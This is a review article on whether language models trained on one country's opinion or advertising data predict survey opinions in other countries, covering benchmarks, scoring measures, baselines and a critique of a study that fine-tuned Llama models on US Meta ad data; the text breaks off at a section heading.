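# Cross-cultural transfer of opinion alignment: whether a model trained on one country's data predicts opinions in others

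## Opinion alignment and how it is scored

Opinion alignment is how closely a language model's answers to survey questions match those of a stated population, such as the adults of one country. For a question with fixed options, the population's opinion distribution is the share of people who pick each option. Researchers can obtain a corresponding distribution from a model and measure the distance between the two. The term also covers training that aims to reduce this distance. Such training uses data about what people think or prefer, often mainly from one country, usually the United States. Cross-cultural transfer is the question of whether a model trained on one country's data also becomes better at predicting opinion in others. This matters to social scientists, some of whom hope to use models as cheap substitutes for respondents where fieldwork is slow or expensive.

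### Training, and where its data come from

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large collection of text. That text contains many people's views, so the model also picks up a rough sense of how people answer questions. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, call this a statistical prior over human opinions. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as survey answers or instructions paired with good replies. In preference tuning, a kind of fine-tuning, raters judge which of two or more responses is better, and training makes responses like the preferred ones more probable. Post-training means all training after pretraining.

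The skew towards one country can enter at each stage. Western companies, especially those in Silicon Valley, built most of the early models, largely from English text and with raters who write English. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) describes a model from the AI company Anthropic that was pretrained mostly on English text. Its human feedback came mainly from North Americans whose demographics roughly matched the US census. Researchers who want to correct this skew often lack the data. *AtlasNLP* (2026), a survey of language datasets by country, found that the median country had data for only 11 of 30 kinds of task, even after excluding countries with fewer than ten dataset records. The United States, China, India and France had broad collections. Psychologists call the populations that their own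 field similarly over-samples WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic).

### The surveys

OpinionQA is the usual benchmark for American opinion. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built it for *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* from 15 polls that the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan US research organisation, ran on its American Trends Panel between 2017 and 2021. Pew recruits the panel's roughly 10,000 members by writing to randomly chosen home addresses. The 1,498 questions cover topics including guns, abortion and driverless cars. Because the polls record respondents' demographics, OpinionQA gives distributions for 60 demographic groups as well as for the whole country. All the respondents live in the United States, so an OpinionQA score doesn't measure how well a model matches opinion in other countries.

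The World Values Survey, an academic project, has run seven waves since 1981, the latest in 66 countries and regions. An international team writes a master questionnaire in English. Each country must translate it into every language that at least 15 per cent of its people speak as a first language, and survey a nationally representative random sample of at least 1,200 adults. Most questions keep the same meaning across countries and waves, which makes comparison possible. Some questions are about facts or personal experience rather than opinions, so Liu and colleagues set those aside and kept 144 from the latest wave. Pew's Global Attitudes surveys are the other large source. Pew designs them centrally, hires local organisations to do the interviews, and includes many questions about current politics.

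Durmus and colleagues built GlobalOpinionQA from 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 2,203 from Global Attitudes and 353 from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey. For each country, they calculated the share of people answering a question who chose each option. Because the dataset contains only these shares and not individual responses, it cannot be used to compare young and old people within a country, unlike OpinionQA.

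The published file, *llm global opinions*, covers countries unevenly. It has figures from more than 40 countries on whether American troops should stay in Iraq, but from only one country on each of Sweden's Moderate Party, Viktor Orbán's handling of refugees, and which Mexican party would deal best with corruption. *Group Preference Optimization* (2023) counts 138 countries, but may count some more than once, since the file lists "India (Current national sample)" and "India (Old national sample)" separately. The file also labels many samples as non-national, including several from China and Brazil. Two countries' average scores can therefore be based on largely different questions and on samples of different quality.

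A few rows are plainly faulty. One, on whether military force defeats terrorism, combines the options of four separate questions that share an opening sentence. The Greek answers fall under the options about terrorism, while the American answers fall under two options about whether working with other countries solves problems. A score that compares the share of answers each option received, ignoring the options' order, shows almost total disagreement between Greeks and Americans on that row, although they were answering different questions.

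Other items refer to a country without naming it, such as a question about satisfaction with democracy "in our country". If the prompt doesn't name a country either, it is unclear which one the question is about. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) draws its questions from GlobalOpinionQA but removed all such items first. In *Dataset Card for GlobalOpinionQA*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) warn more generally that these surveys were not designed for language models and that their validity for that use may be limited.

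### Default and steered answers

A prompt can contain only the survey question. The replies are then the model's default answers, which show whose opinions the model gives when no country is specified. For the Anthropic model, the closest matches were the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Steered answers come from a prompt that names a population. Durmus and colleagues asked how someone from a given country would respond. Santurkar and colleagues tried several wordings for American groups, including an instruction to pretend to be a member of the group, for example a Democrat. Some researchers also put real survey results from the target population into the prompt as examples.

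The distinction between default and steered answers matters for transfer because a model has only one default distribution per question, so it cannot match both Egyptians and Swedes where they disagree. With steering it can, at least in principle. Training might also change one kind of answer without changing the other. Liu and colleagues report that, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.83 for China by default and 0.90 when the prompt told it to answer as a person from that country. For Germany, the same instruction raised the score from 0.88 to 0.91.

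### Reading a distribution off a model

Survey researchers count respondents to find the share who chose each answer. There are several ways to get answer shares from a single model.

The early studies used first-token probabilities. The prompt lists the options as A, B, C and D and ends where the answer letter would come. The model then assigns a probability to every possible next token. The researcher keeps only the probabilities of the four letters and rescales them to sum to 100 per cent. One query yields the whole distribution, so the method takes little compute. However, commercial providers often return only the top 20 or so tokens, and the researcher has to estimate the share of any option not among them.

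In repeated sampling, a researcher asks the model the same question many times and counts the answers. The researcher can instead ask the model to state a percentage for each option. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) gives the example "How much do you trust vaccines?", to which a model might reply 70, 20, 5 and 5 per cent for the options from "a lot" down to "not at all".

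These methods can give very different results for the same model. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) first told a model how often a biased coin came up heads and had it simulate a flip. The model's first-token probabilities for heads and tails were well off the bias it had been given, while the percentages it stated were close. They then tested models on opinion questions from OpinionQA, GlobalOpinionQA and a new set about books. They measured error as total variation distance, which is half the sum of the gaps between the shares (0 is perfect). The steered answers of GPT-4, an OpenAI model, had an error of 0.23 when it stated percentages, 0.28 when it wrote out 30 sample answers, and 0.55 when the researchers used its token probabilities. Giving every option an equal share had an error of 0.36, so GPT-4 was clearly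 better than this baseline by the first two methods and much worse by the third.

Later work mostly supports this. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, compared eight methods over 32 million simulated answers from ten models. Stated percentages gave the best overall match to groups of respondents, and they advise against using token probabilities at all. Their surveys covered only political attitudes in the United States and Germany, so they don't show whether this holds in other countries. *BehaviorBench* (2026) also found stated percentages generally more accurate, but Centaur-70B, one of the models built to reproduce human behaviour, was an exception. It ranked second when the percentages came from repeated sampling and last when it had to state them. A model fine-tuned on individual survey answers might well show the same pattern.

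However, the evidence against token probabilities is not conclusive. Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, used them for 59 countries, compared them with text answers, and found the two highly consistent in their setting.

Preference tuning can also distort alignment scores. Santurkar and colleagues found that text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback, typically put more than 99 per cent of its probability on a single option, whereas people's answers were spread over several. If a researcher scores a model by first-token probabilities before and after this kind of tuning, the score may fall for both Americans and Japanese because the model has become more certain of one answer letter. The researcher could easily mistake that fall for a change of opinion.

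The layout of a question also affects how models answer it. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026), a review, cites tests on US census questions in which shuffling the answer options pushed many models towards equal shares for every option. The models' apparent opinions had partly been preferences for a position or a letter. Durmus and colleagues also shuffled the options and report that their main conclusions held.

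### From two distributions to one score

Researchers compare the human and model distributions on each question to compute a score, then average the scores over the questions. Two scores are common, and both run from 0 to 1.

The Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where moving the whole population by one option costs 1. With N options in order, the largest possible distance is N − 1, so the score is

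1 − W / (N − 1)

where W is the distance. Santurkar and colleagues chose it because most survey options form a scale. If every person answers "a great deal", a model that always answers "a fair amount" is less wrong than one that always answers "not at all", and the Wasserstein score reflects that. "Refused" has no place on such a scale, so they left refusals out and compared them separately.

The order of the options plays no part in the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Call the two sets of shares p and q, and let m be their average, option by option. The divergence is

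½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)

and the score is 1 minus that. It suits questions whose options have no natural order, such as which party would do a better job. *Group Preference Optimization* gives this as the reason for using a Jensen–Shannon measure on GlobalOpinionQA, where the file holds no information about order.

Suppose a question has four ordered options, chosen by 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of respondents in country A and by 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent in country B. Turning A's distribution into B's means moving 30 per cent of respondents three steps, from the first option to the fourth, which adds 0.9 to the distance, and 10 per cent one step, from the second to the third, which adds 0.1. The total distance is 1.0 out of a possible 3, so the Wasserstein score is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. For Jensen–Shannon, the average of the two distributions is 25 per cent on every option. Each country's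 distribution diverges from that average by about 0.15, so the score is 1 − 0.15, or 0.85.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is also easily confused with the Jensen–Shannon *distance*, which is its square root. Here the distance is 0.39, so 1 minus the distance is only 0.61.

| Measure | A against B | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − normalised Wasserstein distance | 0.67 | Santurkar and colleagues; Liu and colleagues |
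| 1 − Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.85 | Jian and colleagues |
| 1 − Jensen–Shannon distance | 0.61 | Durmus and colleagues; *Group Preference Optimization* |
| Total variation distance (lower is better) | 0.40 | Meister and colleagues |

The literature does not always distinguish the divergence from the distance. Jian and colleagues subtract the divergence but cite as a precedent Durmus and colleagues, who subtracted the distance. Using natural logarithms instead of base 2 also raises the score for countries A and B from 0.85 to 0.89. These scores can overstate agreement. Countries A and B hold opposite views and still score 0.85 on one measure, and a flat 25 per cent on each option would score 0.96 against either of them.

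Scores on one measure can't be converted into scores on another, because the measures can rank two models in opposite orders. Suppose everyone in a country picks the first of four options. Model A puts 60 per cent of its answers on the first option and 40 per cent on the last, while model B splits its answers evenly between the first and second. Model B has the higher Wasserstein score (0.83 to 0.60), but model A has the higher Jensen–Shannon divergence score (0.76 to 0.69).

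Readers therefore cannot directly compare scores from different papers. A model that scores 0.86 in one paper may be no better than a model that scores 0.70 in another. It is safer to compare models when they were tested in the same study, on the same questions, by the same method, and scored the same way.

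## What counts as transfer to another country

Even within one study, "the training transferred to country B" can mean several things. A researcher who trains a model on data from country A and then tests it on B may be making any of four claims:

1. The trained model scores high on B.
2. It scores higher on B than it did before training.
3. It scores higher on B than simple predictors do, such as equal shares for every option, A's own answers, or the average of all countries.
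4. It captures how B differs from other countries.

To replace fieldwork in B, the model must beat the simple predictors, which cost almost nothing. It usually must also get the differences between countries right, since those are the main reason to survey more than one.

### The claims in one example

In the previous section's example, country A's answers split 40/30/20/10 per cent across four options, and country B's split 10/20/30/40. Suppose a base model puts 70 per cent on the first option and 10 per cent on each of the others, and researchers then train it on A's survey answers until it reproduces A's distribution exactly. The table gives Wasserstein scores for the base model, the trained model and two other sets of answers.

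| Answers (per cent) | Score on A | Score on B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model: 70/10/10/10 | 0.87 | 0.53 |
| Trained to copy A: 40/30/20/10 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Base model made less certain: 40/20/20/20 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Equal shares: 25/25/25/25 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Training on A raised the score on B from 0.53 to 0.67, although the model learned nothing about B. The score rose because the base model had given the first option far too large a share, and A's answers happen to be less lopsided. Giving every option an equal share, which requires no model, would have scored 0.83. The trained model can't do better on B than A's survey results would, because it only reproduces them.

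Simply making the base model less certain would have helped even more than training on A. This is a risk with preference-tuned models, which often put nearly all their probability on one option. Almost any further training that spreads that probability across more options could raise their scores in most countries.

A model can also get the difference between countries partly right and still score badly. Suppose that, when the prompt names the country, a model gives the four options shares of 85/5/5/5 percent for A and 70/10/10/10 percent for B. With the options numbered 1 to 4, its average answer is 1.3 for A and 1.6 for B, while the real averages are 2.0 and 3.0. The model correctly places B above A, but the gap is less than a third of the real one, and it scores only 0.53 on B. Equal shares for both countries would score 0.83 on each and show no difference between them.

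Real models show a similar pattern. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) compares simulated and actual country averages for the 27 European Union member states. On one outcome, the averages from Anthropic's Claude were too low overall but correlated with the actual averages at 0.65.

A change in a model's answers is also easy to mistake for transfer, even when it brings them little or no closer to the target country's opinions. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) measured how far a prompt about a country shifted a model's answers and how much closer they came to that country's. They changed only the prompt, but the same comparison works for training. When they asked GPT-5.4 to predict how a person from the country would answer, its answers moved by 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1 but came only 0.07 closer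 to the real ones. When they told Qwen3-235B, a Chinese model, that the user was from the country, its answers moved by 0.17 and ended up very slightly further from the real ones.

### Simple predictors

The crudest prediction gives every answer option an equal share of responses, and early models often failed to beat it. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) tested 43 models on 25 questions from a US Census Bureau survey, with the answer options shuffled. Every model's answers were closer to equal shares than to the answers of the US population or of any single state. Even GPT-4's answers were closer to the US population's than to equal shares on only 6 of the 25 questions.

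A ranking of countries can be misleading if a model spreads its answers almost equally across the options, because it will seem most aligned with the most evenly divided populations. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern among US demographic groups, and also among countries in the World Values Survey and Pew's Global Attitudes surveys. They relied on first-token probabilities. Meister and colleagues later showed that GPT-4 could beat a baseline that gives every option an equal share when it stated percentages instead, so the earlier result doesn't show that current models contain no information about these populations. But a high score for a divided country still means little unless it is compared with that baseline's score there. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), a study of European opinion, includes a similar check, using a hypothetical model that always picks the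 middle of the scale.

When the task is to predict individual respondents, the equivalent is to guess the most common answer every time. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) tested models on World Values Survey respondents from twelve countries. Guessing each question's most common answer, regardless of country, was right 52.6 per cent of the time. GPT-4o, which received a description of each respondent, was right 52.8 per cent of the time. Guessing the most common answer in the respondent's own country would have been right 63.2 per cent of the time, which no model matched, including those Ziaei fine-tuned on the survey. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), a simple lookup by demographic group also beat all four language models tested at predicting individual answers, and by a wider margin on the World Values Survey than on an American survey.

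When a model is trained on one country's data, the most informative baseline is that country's own survey results. If a model trained on American data predicts Kenyan opinion no better than the American results do, a researcher could use those results instead of the model.

### Checks on whether the country matters

In a swapped-country control, researchers replace the country named in the prompt with another one drawn at random and score the answers against the original country. If the score hardly falls, the model was mostly reproducing regularities in how people anywhere answer surveys. In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) used this control on models they had fine-tuned on World Values Survey results and found that most of the score remained after the swap.

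A wrong country name may make predictions worse, in which case the control's gap between the right name and a random one overstates what the right name adds. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or Spurious Cue?*, dealt with this by also running prompts that named no country. They gave five recent models ten answers from a real respondent and asked for probabilities on seven other questions, chosen because knowing the country helps to predict them. They scored the forecasts by Brier loss, a squared error that here runs from 0 to 2. Compared with naming no country, naming the true one cut the error by 0.040, and naming a random one raised it by 0.014, though that increase could be due to chance. Comparing only the true and random names would have given a gap of 0.054, which overstates the benefit by about a third if the increase is real.

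Lyu and colleagues also found that, even when the label was random, the forecasts shifted towards the labelled country by about a fifth of the real gap between that country and the average of the six in the study. They shifted just as far when the prompt stated that the label was random. The models evidently had some correct information about how these countries differ, and they applied it whether or not it was relevant to the respondent.

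Own-country advantage is a check on the training data instead of the prompt. It tests whether a model trained on country A fits A better than models trained on other countries do. If models trained on China, Japan and Korea all improve equally on Japan, they have probably learned something about surveys in general. *CAReDiO* (2025) describes a method for building training data for particular cultures and makes this comparison on GlobalOpinionQA. Its Chinese, Japanese and Korean models did better on their own culture than on the other two by 5.3 points of accuracy, compared with 2.4 points for models trained on data from an earlier method. The study also includes a separate analysis of questions on which the cultures disagree, which is sensible because a model trained on either of two countries will fit both where they answer alike.

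The same check works in reverse, by leaving the target country out of training. *GENDIS* (2026) does this for a related task, classifying the stance of YouTube comments about gender from India, Kenya and Nigeria. Classifiers trained only on the target country did about as well as classifiers trained on all three. Classifiers trained only on the other two countries did far worse, with the largest drop for India.

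None of these checks measures how much of the real variation between countries a model reproduces. That requires data from many countries and separate measurements of whether the model's differences between countries are large enough and whether they go in the right direction. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) measured both in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*. Their benchmark was a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated how acceptable 150 everyday scenarios were, each a behaviour in a particular setting. They asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average rating.

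All four models estimated the differences between societies at less than half their real size. For a typical scenario, the correlation between estimated and real averages across societies was only 0.23 to 0.33. A general tendency to give narrow ratings doesn't explain this, since within a single society the models spread their ratings across scenarios more widely than people did. They did much better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper, and none reproduced the measured difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia. These are ratings of norms, so the figures may not carry over to political or religious opinion. However, *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025) also found that models understated differences between countries when predicting life satisfaction, even though the prompts gave each person's country.

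### The average human as a yardstick

The average of all countries' opinion distributions is a harder predictor to beat than equal shares, because it contains information about each question. Liu and colleagues made the fullest comparison, published in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026. They put their 144 World Values Survey questions to eight models: GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-5 from OpenAI, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B and Aya 23 35B. The models gave their default answers as percentages, which the researchers compared with the answers of 66 countries and regions by Wasserstein score.

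GPT-5 had the highest average score across countries, at 0.862. Scores followed a broadly similar pattern across models, with high scores for the United States, Canada, Chile, Thailand, Mongolia and Slovakia, and low scores for Bangladesh, Myanmar, Libya and Egypt. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.897 for the United States and 0.895 for Chile, but 0.788 for Myanmar and 0.786 for Egypt. A Chinese company built DeepSeek-R1, but the model did not match China especially well.

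Liu and colleagues then calculated how well the average human distribution matched each country. They call a country over-aligned if the model matches it better than the average does, under-aligned if the model matches it worse, and appropriately aligned if the two match it equally well. Most countries were under-aligned. DeepSeek-R1 matched the United States about as well as the average did, and it matched some other developed countries better. GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3 and Aya 23 did not match any country better than the average did.

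Chile, Slovakia and Mongolia have some of DeepSeek-R1's highest scores, but all three are under-aligned because the world average matches their answers even better than the model does. Their high scores mostly reflect how close their answers are to that average. More generally, the models scored higher on countries that the average also matched well.

The average can also be too easy to match. The Netherlands and New Zealand don't closely resemble most other countries, so the average is probably a weak predictor for them. Four of the eight models came within 0.02 of the average's score for both, but that apparent success may partly reflect how poorly the average predicts these countries.

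The country-to-country scores show why a single world average predicts some countries poorly. The six countries that DeepSeek-R1 matched best also matched one another well, but they matched the six at the bottom poorly. Among the bottom six, Jordan, Libya and Egypt had similar opinions to one another, while Bangladesh, China and Myanmar each had low scores with most other countries. Egypt's survey results are therefore likely to predict Libya's opinions much better than the world average does, so a model that beats only that average is weak evidence of transfer. The result also depends on which average is used. When Liu and colleagues used regional averages, DeepSeek-R1 still equaled the average for the United States and beat it for Canada, but did worse than the average for Mexico, Guatemala and Puerto Rico.

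Because DeepSeek-R1 scored almost equally on its six best countries, Liu and colleagues suggest that it captures an "average" cross-country view. Their results count against taking this literally, since DeepSeek-R1 did worse than the true average in most countries. Other evidence suggests a skewed average. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemma-4-31B to answer as a typical human. They placed its answers on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which uses World Values Survey responses to arrange societies by how traditional or secular they are and how much they value self-expression over survival. The answers fell among the Catholic countries of Europe.

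Cao and colleagues report a much weaker average: on eight African countries, the average of their training countries scored only 0.51, against 0.77 for an off-the-shelf Llama 3 model. That score is hard to believe, because even countries A and B score 0.61 against each other on the harshest measure. An error in computing this baseline seems more likely than a real gap of that size.

Liu and colleagues treat the average human distribution as the ideal goal, not just a yardstick, because no model can match every country at once. This argument has some force for default answers, but the average may not describe any actual country. If everyone in one country picks the first of four options and everyone in another picks the last, the average is a population split evenly between those two options, even though neither country is divided. That average scores 0.5 on each country.

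The average also doesn't always give the best overall score. Suppose two countries answer like A and one answers like B. Their average is roughly 30/27/23/20, which has a mean Wasserstein score of 0.85 across the three. Copying A would score 0.89, but it would fit the third country worse than the average does. The average also depends on how countries are weighted. Weighting every country equally gives Andorra as much influence as India, while weighting by population lets India and China dominate.

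These difficulties arise only because a default answer has to serve every country. When the prompt names a country, the target is that country's distribution, and the world average is one of the baselines the model should beat.

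## Training on American advertising data

*ALPHA* (Bhattacharyya, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether one country's data can improve predictions of opinion elsewhere. Bhattacharyya and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama models on records of which Americans saw which online advertisements, using no survey answers. They then tested the models on survey questions, some asked only of Americans and some asked around the world. Alignment scores rose by similar amounts on both, a result they describe as "Knowing One Culture Helps Learn Others".

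Bhattacharyya and colleagues list Adobe as the affiliation of six of the eight researchers, and they thank the company for sponsorship on their project page. Adobe sells marketing software, so it has a commercial interest in finding new uses for advertising data.

### The argument that behaviour reveals opinion

*Align Via Actions*, an earlier version of the paper by Bhattacharyya, Agrawal and colleagues, starts from the difficulty and expense of asking people what they think. Pew's survey response rates fell from 43 per cent in the 1990s to below 4 per cent in 2024. Raters are also expensive, and they tend to be young, liberal and well educated. Companies constantly record what people do online, but model developers usually discard signals such as likes and upvotes when preparing pretraining text. If what people do reflects what they think, a model could learn opinions from these records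 without a survey.

In support, Bhattacharyya and colleagues cite psychological research in which attitudes correlated with behavior, including studies of voting and of soldiers in combat. They also give the everyday example that someone who often engages with environmental content probably holds pro-environmental views.

That is plausible for things people choose to do, such as voting, but it is much less clear that it applies to this dataset, because seeing an ad is not an action in the same sense. The paper refers to likes, shares and comments, but the Meta data it describes contain none of these. They record how much the advertiser spent, how many impressions the ad received (the number of times it was shown), and how those impressions divided among groups of people.

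### From ads to training samples

Meta's Ad Library is a public archive of ads on Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The researchers collected English-language ads from it and, after removing duplicates and incomplete entries, kept 1,474,367 ads from 122,636 advertisers. Each ad came with a breakdown of its audience by US state, age group and gender. Llama models read only text, so the researchers replaced images and videos with written descriptions.

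Large states receive more impressions because more people live there. To correct for this, the researchers adjusted each group's impressions for its share of the population in the 2020 US census. California has about 12 per cent of the population but received 16 per cent of the impressions of one Adobe ad, about 1.3 times what its size would predict. After the correction, California still ranked high, but Utah and Oregon rose in the ranking. The researchers treat this ranking as a measure of how interested each state's residents were.

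They turned the ads into more than 50 million training samples, using four tasks:

- In targeted advertisement generation, the model receives an audience, an advertiser, a budget and some keywords, and must write the ad. One sample asks for an Uber ad for people aged 25 to 34, with keywords including "healthcare" and "appointments". The correct answer is a real ad about patients who miss appointments because they lack transport.
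- In target audience prediction, the model receives an ad and must name the age group, gender or states where it did best. For a BuzzFeed quiz on public transport, the answer is Massachusetts, New York and Vermont.
- In transcreation, the model adapts an ad that did well with one group to suit another. One sample starts from a Johnson & Johnson ad that did well among women, about making the world healthier and fairer. The version for men is a drier notice that the company's annual health report is out.
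- In transsuasion, the model rewrites a weak ad as a stronger one for the same audience, where "stronger" means that it had a larger budget or more impressions. One sample gives a DoorDash ad for a Miami sushi restaurant that did poorly among people aged 25 to 34. The correct answer is almost the same ad for a restaurant in San Francisco.

The DoorDash sample shows how noisy the data can be. The instruction is about age, but the two ads differ in city. DoorDash would presumably show a Miami restaurant's ad in Miami regardless of what young people there think of sushi, so the model mostly learns to swap one local restaurant for another. According to *Align Via Actions*, transcreation and transsuasion make up about 85 per cent of the samples. Only about 2 per cent are questions about which age group, gender or state an ad suited best.

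The researchers trained the chat versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (7B, 13B and 70B) and of Llama 3 with 8 billion. They also mixed in ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, to preserve the models' ability to chat, and this addition matters for the global results.

### The correlation between behaviour and opinion

Before training, the researchers checked whether groups that resemble each other in the ad data also resemble each other in Pew surveys. They measured the behavioural similarity of each pair of groups by the Spearman rank correlation between their rankings across the ads, which is high when the same ads did well with both. They based opinion similarity on the Wasserstein distance between the groups' survey answers. The two measures had a correlation of r = 0.87 across pairs of regions (0.83 in the earlier version of the paper) and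 0.65 across pairs of age-gender groups.

The regional correlation of 0.87 may rest on only six data points. *Align Via Actions* describes a comparison of states, but displays Pew opinions only for the four US regions (Northeast, Midwest, South and West), which make six pairs. If the correlation used those six, a value of 0.87 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.99. The printed formula for behavioural similarity also can't be quite what the researchers used, because it would give almost exactly 1 for every pair of states, whereas their heat map runs from about −0.4 to 1.

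Even a strong correlation would show only that similar groups see similar ads. An advertiser who assumes that women of 45 and women of 55 want the same things will target both, and the two groups probably do hold similar opinions. The correlation would then appear even if the data contained no information about how either group responded to the ads. A correlation among Americans also can't show that American behaviour helps predict opinion in other countries.

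### Whose choices ad delivery records

*Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook* (2023) explains that an ad reaches its audience in two steps. The advertiser first defines who is eligible to see it, for example by age, gender or interests. The platform then decides which of the eligible people see it. Viewers' own interest in the ad affects who sees it only indirectly, through what the advertiser and the platform guess about that interest.

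The platform plays a large part in who sees an ad. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, ran ads on Facebook with neutral targeting and still found that delivery was skewed by gender and race, including for real job and housing ads. The advertiser's budget, the ad's content and Facebook's predictions of which users would find an ad relevant all contributed. In *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* (2019), researchers built an ad audience from a roughly gender-balanced group and changed only the job on offer. Facebook delivered ads for supermarket jobs to an audience that was 72 per cent female, and ads for AI jobs to one that was 66 per cent male.

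*Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021) lists other influences that have nothing to do with the ad itself: the time of day, how often different groups log in, and how hard other advertisers are competing for the same people. The census correction doesn't remove any of these. It divides by the number of people who live in a state rather than the number who use Facebook, so a group that rarely logs in will look uninterested in everything.

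Bhattacharyya and colleagues acknowledge that ad delivery depends on population size, audience interest and advertiser targeting. They correct only for population size. The result still reflects targeting, so it doesn't establish which groups are "genuinely more interested", as they claim it does.

The data can still help predict opinion. One of the paper's illustrations pairs the audience of an ad for Seven Weeks Coffee, a brand that markets itself to opponents of abortion, with answers to a Pew question on whether abortion should be legal. Such a company has good reason to learn where its supporters are, so a model could pick up information about opinion from its choice of audience. Facebook's relevance predictions probably contain some too. But this information reflects what marketers assume and an algorithm predicts about American groups, including stereotypes, so it is a weaker basis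 for predicting opinion than the argument from behaviour suggests.

### Scores on American and global questions

The researchers used OpinionQA and OpinionQA-XL, an expanded version they built, for American opinion, and GlobalOpinionQA for global opinion. OpinionQA-XL has 14,554 questions from 119 Pew surveys on 104 topics, nearly ten times as many questions as the original. The tests were zero-shot, meaning the models received no example answers. The table compares each trained model with the chat model it started from, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match.

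| Model | OpinionQA | OpinionQA-XL | GlobalOpinionQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 86.18 → 88.43 (+2.25) | 83.61 → 85.15 (+1.54) | 83.60 → 86.69 (+3.09) |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.92 → 81.41 (+1.49) | 83.93 → 85.16 (+1.23) | 87.01 → 88.30 (+1.29) |
| Llama 2 13B | 84.29 → 89.44 (+5.15) | 81.18 → 85.76 (+4.58) | 84.03 → 87.31 (+3.28) |
| Llama 2 70B | 88.83 → 89.95 (+1.12) | 85.08 → 86.65 (+1.57) | 83.60 → 86.31 (+2.71) |

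The average gain is 2.5 points on OpinionQA and 2.6 on GlobalOpinionQA. The two benchmarks are scored differently, so their points aren't exactly comparable. Still, if the models had learned American opinion and part of it had carried over to other countries, one would expect a clearly larger gain on OpinionQA, the American benchmark, but two of the four models gained more on GlobalOpinionQA.

The two untrained base models in the paper also scored below the trained ones. The base Llama 2 13B scored 83.03 on OpinionQA and 83.13 on GlobalOpinionQA, and the base Llama 3 8B scored 77.80 and 86.82. Training also improved steered answers. When the prompt named an American group, the Llama 2 models matched that group's answers on OpinionQA 1.0 to 2.8 points better after training.

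A model can do well on old surveys because its pretraining data included the published results. To rule this out for American opinion, the researchers also tested the models on surveys from March to August 2023, which come after the pretraining data of Llama 2 and Llama 3. All four trained models still beat their chat versions, by 0.2 to 1.8 points. There is no such test for the global questions.

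Some of the global baselines are doubtful. *CultureBank* (2024), a study of cultural knowledge collected from TikTok and Reddit, reports a GlobalOpinionQA score of 83.6 for both Llama 2 7B and 70B, and *ALPHA* has the same figures. Bhattacharyya and colleagues seem to have copied them instead of rerunning the tests. Their table also lists for GPT-4o the two CultureNLI scores that *CultureBank* reports for the older GPT-4. If the two groups set up the test differently, the gains at 7B and 70B may partly reflect that difference. The 13B gain is also uncertain, because the running text gives scores of 83.75 and 85.61, which would make it 1.9 points instead of 3.3.

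The other two benchmarks measure cultural knowledge, not opinion. On the CultureBank test (which Bhattacharyya and colleagues sometimes call CultureBench), GPT-4 judges whether a model's advice reflects a custom such as not tipping in Japan. After training, the 7B model's score rose from 85.93 to 92.39 on items from Reddit and from 92.08 to 95.87 on items from TikTok. The 13B and 70B models' scores rose by about a point or less on Reddit items and fell slightly on TikTok items, while the 8B model's scores did not change. The 7B model's two scores are identical to those listed for the untrained Llama 3 8B base model, so one of the rows may be a mistake.

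The task in CultureNLI is to judge whether one statement follows from another, and Americans and Indians each gave answers. CultureNLI is the only test in the paper with a separate score for a named foreign country.

| Model | American labels | Indian labels |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 39.20 → 47.14 | 39.50 → 43.92 |
| Llama 3 8B | 39.18 → 42.07 | 39.54 → 43.44 |
| Llama 2 13B | 60.08 → 62.26 | 61.73 → 66.44 |
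| Llama 2 70B | 69.70 → 73.87 | 68.90 → 73.67 |

Three of the four models gained more on the Indian labels than on the American ones. One would expect this if the models had improved at the task in general, since that helps with both sets of labels wherever Americans and Indians agree. The larger Indian gains are hard to explain as knowledge of American culture transferring to India.

### Other kinds of training also raised the global score

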